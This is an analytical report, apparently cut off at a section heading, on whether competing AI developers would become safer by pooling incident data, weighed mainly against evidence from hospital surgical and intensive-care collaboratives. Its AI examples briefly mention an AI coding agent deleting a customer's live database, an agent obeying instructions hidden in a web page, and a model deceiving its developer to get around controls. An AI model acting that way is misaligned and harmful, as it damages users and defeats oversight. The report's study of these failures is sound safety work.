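# Do competing AI developers become safer by pooling incident data, compared with publishing benchmarks alone?

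## What a collaborative adds to a benchmark, and how the difference can be measured

Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for the same customers, and outsiders compare the safety of their models largely by scores on published tests. Some rivals in other dangerous fields, including hospitals, airlines, nuclear operators and chemical firms, go further by giving records of their accidents and close calls to a common body and working together on the failures those records reveal. It is not yet known whether this makes them safer than comparative scores alone would, or whether it would do the same for AI developers. Hospitals have produced much of the controlled evidence, so any answer for AI has to start with them.

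People use the basic terms loosely, so they need fixing first:

- An *incident* is an event in which a system or organisation caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. Example: an AI coding agent deletes a customer's live database.
- A *near miss* could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard. Example: an engineer spots the deletion command and cancels it.
- *Outcome data* are counts of what happened in real use, with the amount of activity that produced them. Example: twelve infections in 4,000 days of catheter use.
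- A *published benchmark* is a comparative safety score open to the public. Example: a hospital's death rate after heart surgery, or the share of harmful requests that an AI model refuses on a fixed test set.
- A *benchmark report* is confidential, and shows one organisation its own results against those of its peers. Example: the quarterly report that Dutch intensive care units receive from their national registry.
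- A *collaborative* is a standing group of organisations that pools incident or outcome data and works jointly to change practice. Example: surgeons across Michigan compare infection rates and copy the hospitals that do best.

The word "incident" has no settled meaning in AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, covers certain harms and one kind of event that can precede harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Firms that follow different definitions would report different kinds of events to a shared pool.

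"Benchmark" means different things in the two fields. A hospital benchmark counts deaths or infections among actual patients, while an AI benchmark usually counts answers to a fixed set of questions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests before release cover the failures developers anticipated, under controlled conditions, and that real use brings others, such as those caused by hostile users or unplanned uses. A hospital that moves from a benchmark to a collaborative already has outcome data, so it gains the joint work. An AI developer that made the same move would gain both the data and the joint work. The benefit could therefore be larger for AI than the hospital studies suggest, but developers would first have to build the system for counting outcomes that hospitals already had. We can't tell from the hospital results whether the extra benefit would outweigh the extra work.

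### From an event to a changed practice

A collaborative reduces harm only if information about an event leads people to change what they do. The right-hand column shows what each firm must do alone when it has only published scores.

| Step | In a collaborative | With published scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Members record events under a shared definition | Left to each firm |
| Pool | A common body combines the records | Nobody does it |
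| Find a common cause | Members compare cases with one another | Left to each firm, from its own cases |
| Agree a change | Members settle on a practice | Left to each firm |
| Carry it out | Each member, with help and pressure from peers | Left to each firm |
| Measure again | The common body repeats the count of outcomes | Testers rerun the test or publish a new rate |

A collaborative differs most from a league table in the middle rows. McGowan, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?*, interviewed 38 people involved in Michigan's statewide hospital collaboratives. A coordinating centre standardised and audited the data and applied risk adjustment, a statistical correction for the fact that some hospitals treat sicker patients. Members then looked for a surgeon or hospital with unusually good results, worked out what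 that team did differently, and spread the practice. The centre also put struggling hospitals in touch with others that had overcome the same problems. The rules barred members from using the data for commercial advantage. This is a plausible account of how a collaborative works, but McGowan and colleagues studied a successful programme without comparing it to a failed one, and collaboratives that achieved nothing may well have had coordinating centres too.

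In practice the process often stops at detection. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, asked hospitals whether they had recorded harm events that its own reviewers had found among Medicare patients. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that half were missed, often because staff did not regard the event as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice. According to Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered about 266 events; 49% of the events had never entered a hospital's systems, and for another 16% the answers did not make clear whether they had. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and fewer still led to any improvement.

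Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, and they stress that collecting reports does not by itself lower risk. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that near-miss reporting should be voluntary, since an overly broad legal duty to report could discourage firms from sharing early warnings. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it has an interest in keeping reporting voluntary, but its argument has merit regardless.

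A Dutch trial tested the later steps in 30 intensive care units (De Vos, van der Veer and colleagues, 2015, *A multifaceted feedback strategy alone does not improve the adherence to organizational guideline-based standards*). Half the units, chosen at random, received only the usual quarterly benchmark report. The others also got fuller monthly reports, set up a local improvement team and had two visits from the researchers. The targets were two staffing standards: no more than 80% of beds full, and at least one nurse for every two patients. Across 67,237 nursing-shift records from the 24 units that supplied valid data, the extra feedback produced no improvement on either standard. Most of the actions the teams planned were to check the data or understand the shortfall. Few addressed how the unit planned its beds and nurses, and the programme gave the teams no tools for that. The units did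 not work with each other, so the trial is evidence against richer feedback as a solution, but it did not test joint work.

### What six developers could see that one could not

The clearest arithmetic case for pooling concerns the search for a common cause, because a single event rarely reveals a pattern. Suppose that one failure mode, say an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page, causes on average 0.5 incidents a year at each of six developers. Suppose also that a safety team starts looking for a common cause once it has seen two. If incidents arrive at random and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and with a mean of λ incidents a year

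P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

One developer expects λ = 0.5 cases a year, so its chance of seeing at least two in a year is 1 − 0.607 × 1.5, or about 9%. The six together have λ = 3, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.050 × 4, or about 80%. On average, a lone developer sees its second case after four years, and the pool sees its second after eight months.

Pooling helps most with failures that are too rare for one firm to notice but common enough for six firms to notice together. If each developer averaged five incidents a year, each would have a 96% chance of seeing at least two in a year on its own. At 0.05 incidents a year per developer, all six together would have less than a 4% chance.

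The calculation also assumes equal rates, independence and full reporting. The assumption of equal rates matters least to the pool's figure, which depends only on the total, but it matters a good deal to who benefits. If one developer has 2.5 incidents a year and the other five have 0.1 each, the first already has a 71% chance of seeing the pattern alone, and pooling raises that only to 80%. Each of the others goes from about 0.5% to 80%. This makes pooling an awkward arrangement, because the developer with the most incidents to disclose learns the least from it.

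Incidents are not independent when they share a cause, for instance when someone publishes an attack that works on all six models. If every incident affected all six at once, the chance that the pool receives two or more reports in a year would drop to 39%, which is the chance of at least one such incident, although six simultaneous reports would be hard to miss.

Full reporting is the weakest assumption. If developers record and share only half of their incidents, the pool's chance falls from 80% to 44%. It falls just as far if three of the six stay out, including any that are free-riding, that is, using what others share while withholding their own data. And hospitals do worse than half. Under US rules hospitals must report some harm events to Medicare's administrators or to their state, and according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*,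 they had reported 5 of the 15 such events in its sample. Fifteen events are a thin basis for anything. But if developers noticed half of their incidents and passed on a third of those, the pool's λ would be 0.5 and its chance 9%, the figure for one developer with perfect records. (A lone developer that noticed only half of its own incidents would be under 3%, so the pool would still be ahead.)

The formula also implicitly assumes that somebody will recognise when two reports describe the same failure. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues note that none covers the whole archive.

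### What counts as evidence of a gain

Most studies of hospital collaboratives compare the members before and after they joined. Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, are wary of this evidence. An earlier review had found that three quarters of studies reported improvement on at least half of their main outcomes, but most of the data came from the participants themselves, and studies generally based their conclusions on the sites that finished. The most robust review that Zamboni and colleagues cite found a median effect on patients' health of under two percentage points. Many of these collaboratives also lasted only 6 to 15 months, according to the trial protocol *Scaling up Quality Improvement for Surgical Teams (QIST)*, so they provide limited evidence about a permanent pool of incident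 data.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate a programme's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. Organisations tend to launch safety programmes when everyone is already worried about the problem, and worried people make changes whether or not they join. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) call this a rising tide in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*. One of their examples is a collaborative of US HIV clinics. The share of patients whose virus was under control rose from 41% to 52% at member clinics and from 44% to 50% at clinics outside the collaborative. The difference between the two gains could have been due to chance (p = 0.18), and only 25 of the 40 outside clinics chosen for comparison had supplied enough data.

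An evaluation should therefore at least compare members with non-members, though this comparison can mislead in both directions. The programme will look less effective than it is if non-members pick up the members' lessons, which is a risk for any pool whose findings leak or whose members publish. It may also look more effective than it is, because the organisations that volunteer may already have been improving. Voluntary membership can distort simple trends as well. Van der Kooi, Smid and colleagues (2019), in *Catheter-Related Bloodstream Surveillance and a Patient Safety Program*, tracked a voluntary Dutch scheme that grew from 9 hospitals to 43 in five years. A change in membership on that scale can move an average by itself, so they analysed the hospitals by year of joining. Comparing collaboratives with benchmarks also requires non-members that have comparative scores. A study of surgery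 in Michigan and Illinois comes close to that design.

Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. An unusually bad year is partly bad luck, so a better one usually follows whatever anyone does. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) followed 172 warnings to English hospitals about high death rates for particular conditions. The risk of death fell by 61% within nine months of an alert. But the letters generally went out about three months after the death rate had crossed the threshold, and in those three months average monthly deaths had already dropped from 3.77 to 2.49. Some hospitals may have been watching their own figures and acted early, but Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone may have triggered up to 19% of alerts, and they do not claim that the warnings caused the fall. *Association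 Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Hospital Readmission Performance* (Hoffman and Yakusheva, 2020) found that, among US hospitals facing fines for excess readmissions, regression to the mean could explain between 35% and 48% of the later improvement, depending on the condition. If AI developers founded a collaborative after their worst year, the next year would probably be better anyway, and people would credit the collaborative for the improvement.

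Counts of reports are the most misleading measure, because a good programme should make them rise. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that HHS OIG found in 2012 that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, compared with 49% in its latest study. Its surveys found harm among roughly a quarter of Medicare inpatients both times, so recorded harm would have grown between two and a half and three and a half times while patients were about as safe as before. Sometimes there is no earlier count to compare with. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of an English programme against catheter infections, reports that staff at 16 of 17 participating intensive care units said they had started collecting infection data because of the programme. Deaths, or harm that outside reviewers find in the records, are more reliable measures because they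 depend less on anyone's willingness to report.

Staggered entry deals with some of this. In a stepped-wedge trial, every organisation eventually joins, researchers draw the order at random, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Because membership grows over time, the analysis has to adjust for any underlying trend. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* gives a worked example in which this adjustment turned an apparent small benefit into a possible harm, though the result was not statistically significant. Zamboni and colleagues cite a stepped-wedge trial of a British collaborative on abdominal surgery that found no evidence of better survival.

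Randomising whole organisations, some to join and some to stay out, is the strongest design because it removes self-selection. A general trend can still improve both groups, and the design needs many organisations. De Vos and colleagues calculated that they needed 23 units to detect an improvement of 21 percentage points. With six frontier developers, three in the pool and three outside, there are only 20 ways to draw the groups. If pooling had no effect, all three members would still end the year safer than all three outsiders by chance one time in 20, and either that result or its reverse would occur one time in ten. A test that assumes only the random draw therefore could not reach the usual two-sided 5% threshold, however large the effect.

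## Surgery in Michigan and Illinois: benchmark reports with and without joint work

Surgical collaboratives in Michigan and Illinois come closest to the comparison this question needs. Their member hospitals received the same kind of confidential benchmark report as hundreds of hospitals elsewhere, but also did joint work. If members improved faster, the cause must be the joint work or some other difference between them and the other hospitals.

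### The report that both groups received

The benchmark reports come from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which the American College of Surgeons adapted from a scheme for veterans' hospitals and launched in 2004. More than 700 hospitals have adopted it (Bilimoria, McGee and colleagues, 2023, *Development of the Illinois Surgical Quality Improvement Collaborative (ISQIC)*).

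*Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment* (Montroy, Breau and colleagues, 2016) describes how NSQIP collects its data. A trained reviewer at each hospital reads patients' records and enters up to 135 items per patient, covering how ill the patient was before surgery, what the surgeons did, and what went wrong in the next 30 days, including after discharge. Most large hospitals enter the first 40 eligible operations in each eight-day period, so they have little opportunity to select only the operations that went well. NSQIP audits the entries, and the agreement rate in 2008 was 98.4%.

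Twice a year, each hospital gets a report comparing its actual number of complications with the number a statistical model predicts, given how sick its patients were. A hospital with 60 infections and a predicted 50 has a ratio of 1.2. Since 2011, NSQIP has used odds ratios from a related model, which hospitals read in much the same way. The report also ranks the hospital and marks results that stand out. In the reports described in Cook County Health's *NSQIP Presentation* (2024), a red H means a hospital needs to improve and a green L means it is exemplary.

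A surgeon who sees a red H for infections still has to work out what to change. When Bilimoria and colleagues surveyed Illinois hospitals in 2013, surgeons said they had little training in fixing the problems they found, and most hospitals had few staff and little money for that work.

Hospitals can also keep their results private. Medicare began publishing NSQIP results on its website in October 2012, but only for hospitals that volunteered (Dahlke, Chung and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluation of initial participation in public reporting*). The surgical evidence therefore compares joint work with private scores. Hospitals might try harder to improve when patients and the press can see their scores, so these studies answer only part of the question about published benchmarks.

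### What the reports achieved alone

In February 2015 the medical journal JAMA published two studies of whether NSQIP hospitals improved faster than others. Both used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at non-participating hospitals from the change at participating ones.

Osborne and colleagues used Medicare records from 2003 to 2012 on 1,226,479 patients who had general or vascular surgery. They matched 263 NSQIP hospitals with 526 similar hospitals outside the programme and followed outcomes for three years after enrolment. *Association of Hospital Participation in a Surgical Outcomes Monitoring Program* (Etzioni, Wasif and colleagues, 2015) covers 345,357 hospital stays for planned surgery at 113 academic hospitals between 2009 and 2013. About half of the stays were at NSQIP hospitals. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours NSQIP, and brackets show 95% confidence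 intervals.

| Outcome | Osborne and colleagues (relative risk after three years) | Etzioni and colleagues (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.96 (0.89–1.03) | 1.04 (0.94–1.14) |
| Serious complications | 0.96 (0.91–1.00) | 0.98 (0.94–1.03) |
| Any complication | not measured | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) |
| Readmission | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | not measured |

Neither study found a statistically significant benefit. NSQIP hospitals improved over time, but so did the others, according to The University Record's *Issuing hospital 'report cards' had no impact on surgical outcomes*. This background trend probably explains much of the older, more favourable evidence. *Does surgical quality improve in the American College of Surgeons* (2009) found improvement across all participating hospitals, which Infection Control Today's *Hospitals Participating in ACS NSQIP Significantly Improve Surgical Outcomes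 Over Time* puts at 250 to 500 complications prevented per hospital per year. But the study did not compare them with non-participating hospitals.

The two 2015 designs partly offset each other's weaknesses. Etzioni and colleagues excluded a hospital's later cases if it joined or left NSQIP during the study, so they could have missed a one-off gain in the first years of membership, which Osborne and colleagues did study.

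The College of Surgeons objected that both studies relied on insurance claims, which it considers too inaccurate for counting surgical complications (reported in The Hospitalist's *Not the final word*). It also said that hospitals tend to work on one complication at a time, so a total across all complications could hide real progress (reported in MDedge's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements*). Both points are fair, and errors in the claims could well hide a small benefit. Such errors matter much less for deaths, which are hard to miscode, and deaths didn't fall faster at NSQIP hospitals either.

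Osborne's study also has a conflict of interest. It came from the University of Michigan, which runs the state's surgical collaborative, and MDedge reports that one co-author had ties to ArborMetrix, a data firm. Lecture slides by Campbell (2013), the collaborative's leader, show ArborMetrix in the collaborative's reporting system. But Etzioni, at the Mayo Clinic, reached the same conclusion from different data.

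The results do not prove that reports are useless. In its review *Surgical Report Cards*, AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, concludes that the stronger studies tend to find no significant benefit but have confidence intervals too wide to exclude a worthwhile one. Osborne's figure for serious complications fits this description, since it is compatible with a reduction of up to 9%. Etzioni's figure for all complications is compatible with a reduction of up to about 3%.

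Montroy and colleagues pooled before-and-after results from 11 studies of NSQIP hospitals to find out whether hospitals have to do more than read their reports. Superficial wound infections fell by 45% in hospitals that had adopted a specific programme against infections, and by 19% in those that had only monitored their reports. Infections in organs or the abdominal cavity fell by 40% in the first group and rose by 15% in the second, though that rise may have been chance.

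This result supports joint work less strongly than it appears to, because the monitoring group included hospitals that also worked jointly. The group consisted of two studies, one of ten hospitals in Tennessee and the other of 16 in Michigan, which together supplied about four fifths of all the patients in the review. The Tennessee hospitals were a collaborative, and ECRI's *Collaborative Improved Surgical Outcomes and Reduced Costs for Participating Hospitals* (2012) reports that the collaborative reduced cases of acute kidney failure by 25% in a year. The Michigan hospitals were very probably the state's collaborative, which had 16 members at the time. Montroy and colleagues classed both groups as having no programme because neither study described a specific protocol.

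In effect, the review compares single hospitals that targeted one complication with collaboratives that had no set protocol. The single hospitals did better, but this is weak evidence either way. Eight of the nine single-hospital studies had fewer than 1,000 patients. The hospitals had also used their reports to choose what to work on, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean. Montroy and colleagues warn that hospitals whose programmes failed may never have published.

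### What Michigan added

Michigan's surgical collaborative began in 2005. Its leader, the surgeon Darrell Campbell, expected competition to hinder it because hospitals were struggling to survive in a weak local economy, according to Michigan Medicine's *How Big Data Brings Big Gains in Surgical Quality*. Three arrangements made it easier for rivals to share.

The first was the ban on using the data commercially, which appears in Campbell's slides as part of a "Blood Oath" ("no billboards"). Members also promised to keep what they heard in meetings confidential and to have no secrets from one another.

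The second was money from the state's dominant health insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, which covered the programme's whole cost. It paid hospitals for taking part, whatever their results, so recording failures honestly did not reduce a hospital's payment. According to figures Campbell presented, a patient with complications cost the hospital $10,178 more than one without, and the insurer paid the hospital $7,645 more, about three quarters of the extra cost. The insurer therefore saved money when complications fell at any of the hospitals. Infection Control Today's *Surgical complications drop hospitals share patient safety data* reports that complications had to fall by only 1.8% a year for three years to cover the cost of the programme.

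Finally, the insurer could not see any single hospital's results. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Statewide hospital collaboration reduces complications from surgeries, improves quality* (2010) explains that a coordinating centre at the University of Michigan Health System held and analysed the data. The insurer calls the centre a third party, but the university's hospital was also a member and competed with the others for patients. The other hospitals evidently accepted that a competitor would hold their data, at least under these rules. Surgeons told McGowan and colleagues that they trusted the process partly because the insurer could not use the figures to steer patients elsewhere.

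Members met every quarter, and teams visited the best-performing hospitals to learn from them, according to IHPI, the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Written reports hid the names of other hospitals, but a nurse told McGowan and colleagues that at meetings the centre's leader would call on a surgeon with a poor infection rate to explain it in front of everyone.

Members also compared what they did in the operating theatre. According to Campbell's slides, patients received antibiotics within an hour before the first cut in 82% of cases, but when an operation lasted more than three hours, only 7% got the repeat dose they needed. A report on infection rates would not have shown that gap, which is far more useful for a surgeon to know about than a ranking.

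Campbell and colleagues compared the 16 Michigan hospitals with 126 NSQIP hospitals in other states in *Accelerating the pace of surgical quality improvement* (2010).

| | Michigan collaborative | NSQIP hospitals elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 35,422 | 280,277 |
| Complications, first period | 10.7% | 12.4% |
| Complications, second period | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| Odds of a complication, second period against first | 0.898 | 1.000 |

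Complications in Michigan fell by about one per hundred operations, while the rate elsewhere did not change. The difference between the two odds ratios was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Deaths did not fall in either group. Both groups collected data through NSQIP, with the same definitions and the same kind of trained reviewer, so the College's complaint about insurance claims does not apply.

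Later reports from Michigan claim more, but their figures are easy to misread. McGowan and colleagues cite a 2.6% fall in complications between 2005 and 2009, again better than the national programme, while IHPI's *To make surgery safer & less-expensive for all* gives a 20% fall in five years. Both could describe much the same change. Becker's ASC Review's *Michigan Collaborative Yields Significant Improvements in Surgical Complications, Cost-Savings* equates the 2.6% with 2,500 fewer patients harmed each year. That would require about 96,000 operations a year if 2.6% means percentage points, but almost a million if it means 2.6% of a rate near 10%. Percentage points are much more plausible, and a fall of 2.6 points from a starting rate of 13% would be a 20% fall. The 20% claim comes from the collaborative's leaders, so it is not independent confirmation.

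### Illinois: 21 components at once

By 2014 about 20 collaboratives were using NSQIP data, and the founders of the Illinois group had talked to several of them. Bilimoria and colleagues describe a growing worry that hospitals would not keep their gains if they only met and shared a measurement system. The founders therefore designed 21 components and introduced them together in 56 hospitals that performed 60% of all surgery in the state.

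| Area | What hospitals received or had to do |
|---|---|
| Training | Twelve online modules on improvement methods, classes in handling data, and a duty to present results to the hospital's board |
| Comparison | Reports against other Illinois hospitals, including how often staff followed agreed practices; surveys of safety culture; estimates of money saved |
| Help with changes | An experienced surgeon as mentor, a coach, one statewide project a year with ready-made materials, and two local projects |
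| Contact | Two conferences a year, more than 30 webinars in three years, and site visits to 25 hospitals |
| Money | Payments towards NSQIP fees, data staff and travel; grants of $5,000 to $25,000 for local projects |

Money mattered a great deal to recruitment. NSQIP cost a hospital at least $110,000 a year in fees and staff, and only nine Illinois hospitals had joined before 2014. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Illinois, which dominated the state's market, agreed to fund the first three years. Federal law helped by requiring most insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference, so the insurer could not have kept all of this money as profit. Bilimoria's *Developing Your Research Program* (2017) lists $22.2 million for the collaborative and another $1.8 million for rural hospitals. The organisers had planned for about 25 hospitals, and more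 than twice as many joined.

Legal protection turned out to matter little. The collaborative registered as a federal Patient Safety Organization, a status meant to keep its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits. The paperwork was so heavy that only six of the 56 hospitals signed up, and the organisers abandoned the scheme and advise others against it. Hospitals went on pooling data without it, though they may have had some protection under state law.

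The first statewide project addressed blood clots after surgery. Members found that up to 18% of patients missed at least part of their preventive medication, most often because nobody had prescribed it or the patient refused it. Clots then fell by 30% across the state. In the second project, 32 large hospitals adopted a set of measures against infection after bowel surgery. The share of patients who received at least three quarters of the measures rose from 20% to 50%. Superficial infections fell by 30%, which Bilimoria and colleagues call only a trend.

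These are before-and-after results, reported by the people who ran the programme. In the third year, funded hospitals had to show a statistically significant improvement in at least one major outcome to keep their money, and all of them did. That success rate is remarkable because the improvement required can be large. If a hospital records 1,300 operations a year, the minimum in Illinois, and 2% of them lead to a particular complication, it would have to cut the rate to about 1% to show a significant fall from one year to the next. Some hospitals surely managed that, but each hospital's own staff recorded the complications on which its funding depended, and a hospital with several projects had several chances to pass.

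*Changes in surgical outcomes in a statewide quality improvement collaborative* uses a better design. It compares 48 Illinois hospitals with NSQIP hospitals nationally, from the baseline to the third year, using the same difference-in-differences method as the 2015 studies. This removes any trend the two groups share. It cannot isolate the effect of joint work, though, because 28 of the 47 larger Illinois hospitals joined NSQIP and the collaborative at the same time, so they began measuring and cooperating together. The 30% falls in clots and infections cannot replace this comparison, and on their own they are not controlled evidence that Illinois repeated Michigan's success.

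The organisers in Illinois ran one randomised experiment. During the infection project, they gave surgeons at randomly chosen hospitals an electronic dashboard of their own performance, on top of everything else the collaborative provided. The dashboard had no effect, which agrees with the Dutch intensive care trial. But the Illinois experiment did not test joint work either, because all the hospitals in it were already working together.

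### Selection, regional trends and money

Michigan's advantage over other NSQIP hospitals is therefore the main evidence here that joint work adds something to a benchmark report. The hospitals were not randomised, so other explanations need checking.

Selection is a smaller problem than usual because the comparison hospitals had also volunteered for NSQIP. But the Michigan hospitals had also agreed to pool their results, so they may have been more determined to improve from the start. Campbell and colleagues split their data into only two periods, so the data can't show whether Michigan's complication rate was already falling. Regression to the mean seems unlikely to explain much, since Michigan began with a lower rate than the other hospitals, although its starting rate of 10.7% could still have been unusually high for Michigan.

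With 35,000 patients, the result is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who fell ill. A regional trend is harder to rule out, because all the members were in one state and anything else that improved Michigan's hospitals in those years would produce the same figures. The improvements the collaborative reported included fewer blood infections and fewer cases of pneumonia in patients on ventilators, but Michigan's intensive care units had their own campaign against catheter infections in the same decade. That campaign may explain some of the improvement.

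Money is the hardest explanation to rule out with this evidence. An insurer paid for the Michigan hospitals' participation. This is only partly a rival explanation, because the money funded the meetings and visits that made up the joint work. But it also paid for staff time, and no insurer gave similar sums to a group of hospitals that worked alone. Ten of the first 46 Illinois hospitals joined without the insurer's support, which could have allowed a partial test, but Bilimoria and colleagues give no separate results for them.

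The hospitals' choices after the Illinois funding ended in 2017 are better evidence of whether members found the work worthwhile. Only three hospitals left the collaborative. Many of the others dropped NSQIP, the national benchmark, which had high fees, but continued the joint work using the collaborative's own cheaper data system.

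## Heart surgery, intensive care and newborn care: large gains tested against controls

Hospitals in Michigan and Illinois saw their comparative results in private, so evidence on the effect of public scores has to come from elsewhere, such as heart surgery. Around 1990, two neighbouring parts of the United States tried to reduce deaths after coronary artery bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked heart artery. New York State published each hospital's death rate, while surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their results only with one another and visited each other's hospitals to watch their colleagues work.

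### Bypass surgery with public scores and with a closed group

New York's health department began collecting data on bypass patients in 1989, including the risk factors needed to adjust death rates. Its report on 1994 covered 31 hospitals and listed the death rate of every surgeon who had performed more than 200 bypasses in three years, according to Cost Management for Cardiac Care's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (1997). Over five years, the state's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass patients fell by more than 40%. Publication may not explain the whole decline, because hospitals across the state also started improvement projects in response to the figures.

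The northern New England surgeons formed a collaborative that included all 23 heart surgeons in the three states. *A Regional Intervention to Improve the Hospital Mortality* (O'Connor and colleagues, 1996) describes how it combined feedback of outcome data, training in improvement methods, and visits to other hospitals. Deaths in hospital fell to 24% below the number expected from the patients' condition.

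New York's larger fall doesn't show that publication is the better method, because the programmes covered different years and started from different death rates. A risk-adjusted rate can also fall without any fewer deaths if hospitals start recording risk factors they used to leave out, because the statistical model then predicts more deaths. Surgeons named in a public report have a strong reason to record every risk factor.

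Both falls are also before-and-after figures. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) compared them with the trend in Massachusetts, which had neither public reporting nor a regional collaborative. Risk-adjusted deaths after bypass surgery fell by a comparable amount there between 1990 and 1994, so the background trend could account for most or all of the improvement in the other two regions.

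New York compares more favourably with the country as a whole. Among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally, according to *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*. For every 100 deaths before the fall, New York had 67 afterwards, 17% fewer than the 81 it would have had if it had followed the national trend. More than half of New York's fall would have happened anyway, but the rest is still a large effect for a safety programme.

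These comparisons are consistent, since Massachusetts may also have improved faster than the country. If it did, something other than report cards can produce that kind of improvement, though a single state is a weak control whichever result it gives. Publication looks less effective in Cleveland, where a local programme published hospitals' results. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review, includes a study in which Cleveland's death rate fell no faster than the rate in the rest of Ohio. In another Cleveland study, hospitals that the programme had identified as unusually good or bad did not change significantly more than the others.

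### Which patients surgeons operated on

Publishing death rates gives surgeons a reason to avoid patients who are likely to die. Risk adjustment should remove that reason, but only if surgeons trust it. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports Medicare data showing that the share of older New Yorkers who went out of state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992. This is evidence against critics' claim that New York was sending large numbers of patients to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Older heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass.

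Dranove and colleagues (2003) looked for a less visible kind of selection by studying older heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, in New York and Pennsylvania, which also had report cards. Report cards can influence who gets a bypass but not who has a heart attack, so this group is harder to distort by selecting patients. After the report cards appeared, surgeons performed more bypasses but on healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse overall. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* summarises the study as finding marginal statistical evidence that average mortality rose by 0.45 percentage points.

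This fits the Medicare figures better than it seems. Suppose 4 in 100 bypass patients die. If surgeons add 25 healthier patients, each with a 1% risk, the death rate drops to 3.4% although nobody operates any better. Risk adjustment corrects only for recorded differences between patients, so it misses risks that surgeons notice but the data omit. A count of patients leaving the state would also miss anyone who stayed in the state and had no operation.

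The northern New England surgeons had much less to gain from turning patients away because the public couldn't see their results, which is an advantage of a closed group. But this doesn't show that the group's joint work saved lives, since mortality fell by a similar amount in Massachusetts without it.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

The most famous result in this field comes from the Keystone project, the campaign in Michigan's intensive care units that may have helped the state's surgical collaborative. The project aimed to reduce bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, narrow tubes that doctors insert into a large vein until the tip is close to the heart. Doctors already had good evidence for five precautions: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, covering the patient with full sterile drapes, choosing a vein under the collarbone where possible, and removing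 catheters once the patient no longer needs them.

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days (ten patients on catheters for ten days make 100 catheter-days). The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 within 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. Half the units started at or below 2.7, and a minority with very high rates pulled up the mean. The summary *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports a 66% reduction, although the mean fell by 82%. The 66% figure is presumably the study's regression estimate and is safer to quote.

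The original study had no control group, but *Explaining Matching Michigan* cites two later studies that did. In the first, deaths in hospital fell faster at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly faster. Hospitals can reduce deaths on the premises by discharging patients sooner, which weakens this result. The second study, a trial that randomised hospitals outside Michigan, is better evidence. Hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the background trend. The programme as a whole therefore probably works, though we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from hospitals working together.

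In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) argue that the intensive care units did need to work together, and reject the popular view that a simple checklist was enough. They give six reasons for the project's success, starting with recruitment. Forty units answered an invitation in the state hospital association's newsletter. As word spread, others asked to join, until the project covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds and staying out had become awkward.

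Members then became a community through conference calls, which were weekly at first, and workshops of up to 500 people every six months. The hospital teams gradually took over most of the agenda. They discussed practical problems such as how to handle colleagues who refused to follow the rules. The leaders also persuaded staff to see infections as avoidable harm instead of a normal hazard of intensive care. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of errors that began with a catheter infection, and showed that infection rates varied widely between units.

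With the checklist, a nurse on the ward watched each insertion and could now stop a doctor who skipped a step. The leaders told nurses to call them if a doctor carried on regardless. No nurse ever called, but some reported that threatening to call worked very well.

The last two reasons were data and sanctions. Each hospital could compare its infection rate with those of the whole group, with the other names removed, and the project published nothing about individual units. Some teams chose to identify themselves to others so they could discuss the differences. If a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still didn't arrive, they asked the unit to leave. No hospital left. This addressed free-riding, because a unit that kept withholding its data would lose access to the comparison.

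The account is persuasive, but two of its five authors had led the project. Dixon-Woods and her co-authors were explaining a success after the fact, and nobody had studied the units from the inside while the project ran. Something close to a test of their explanation followed in England.

### The same programme in England

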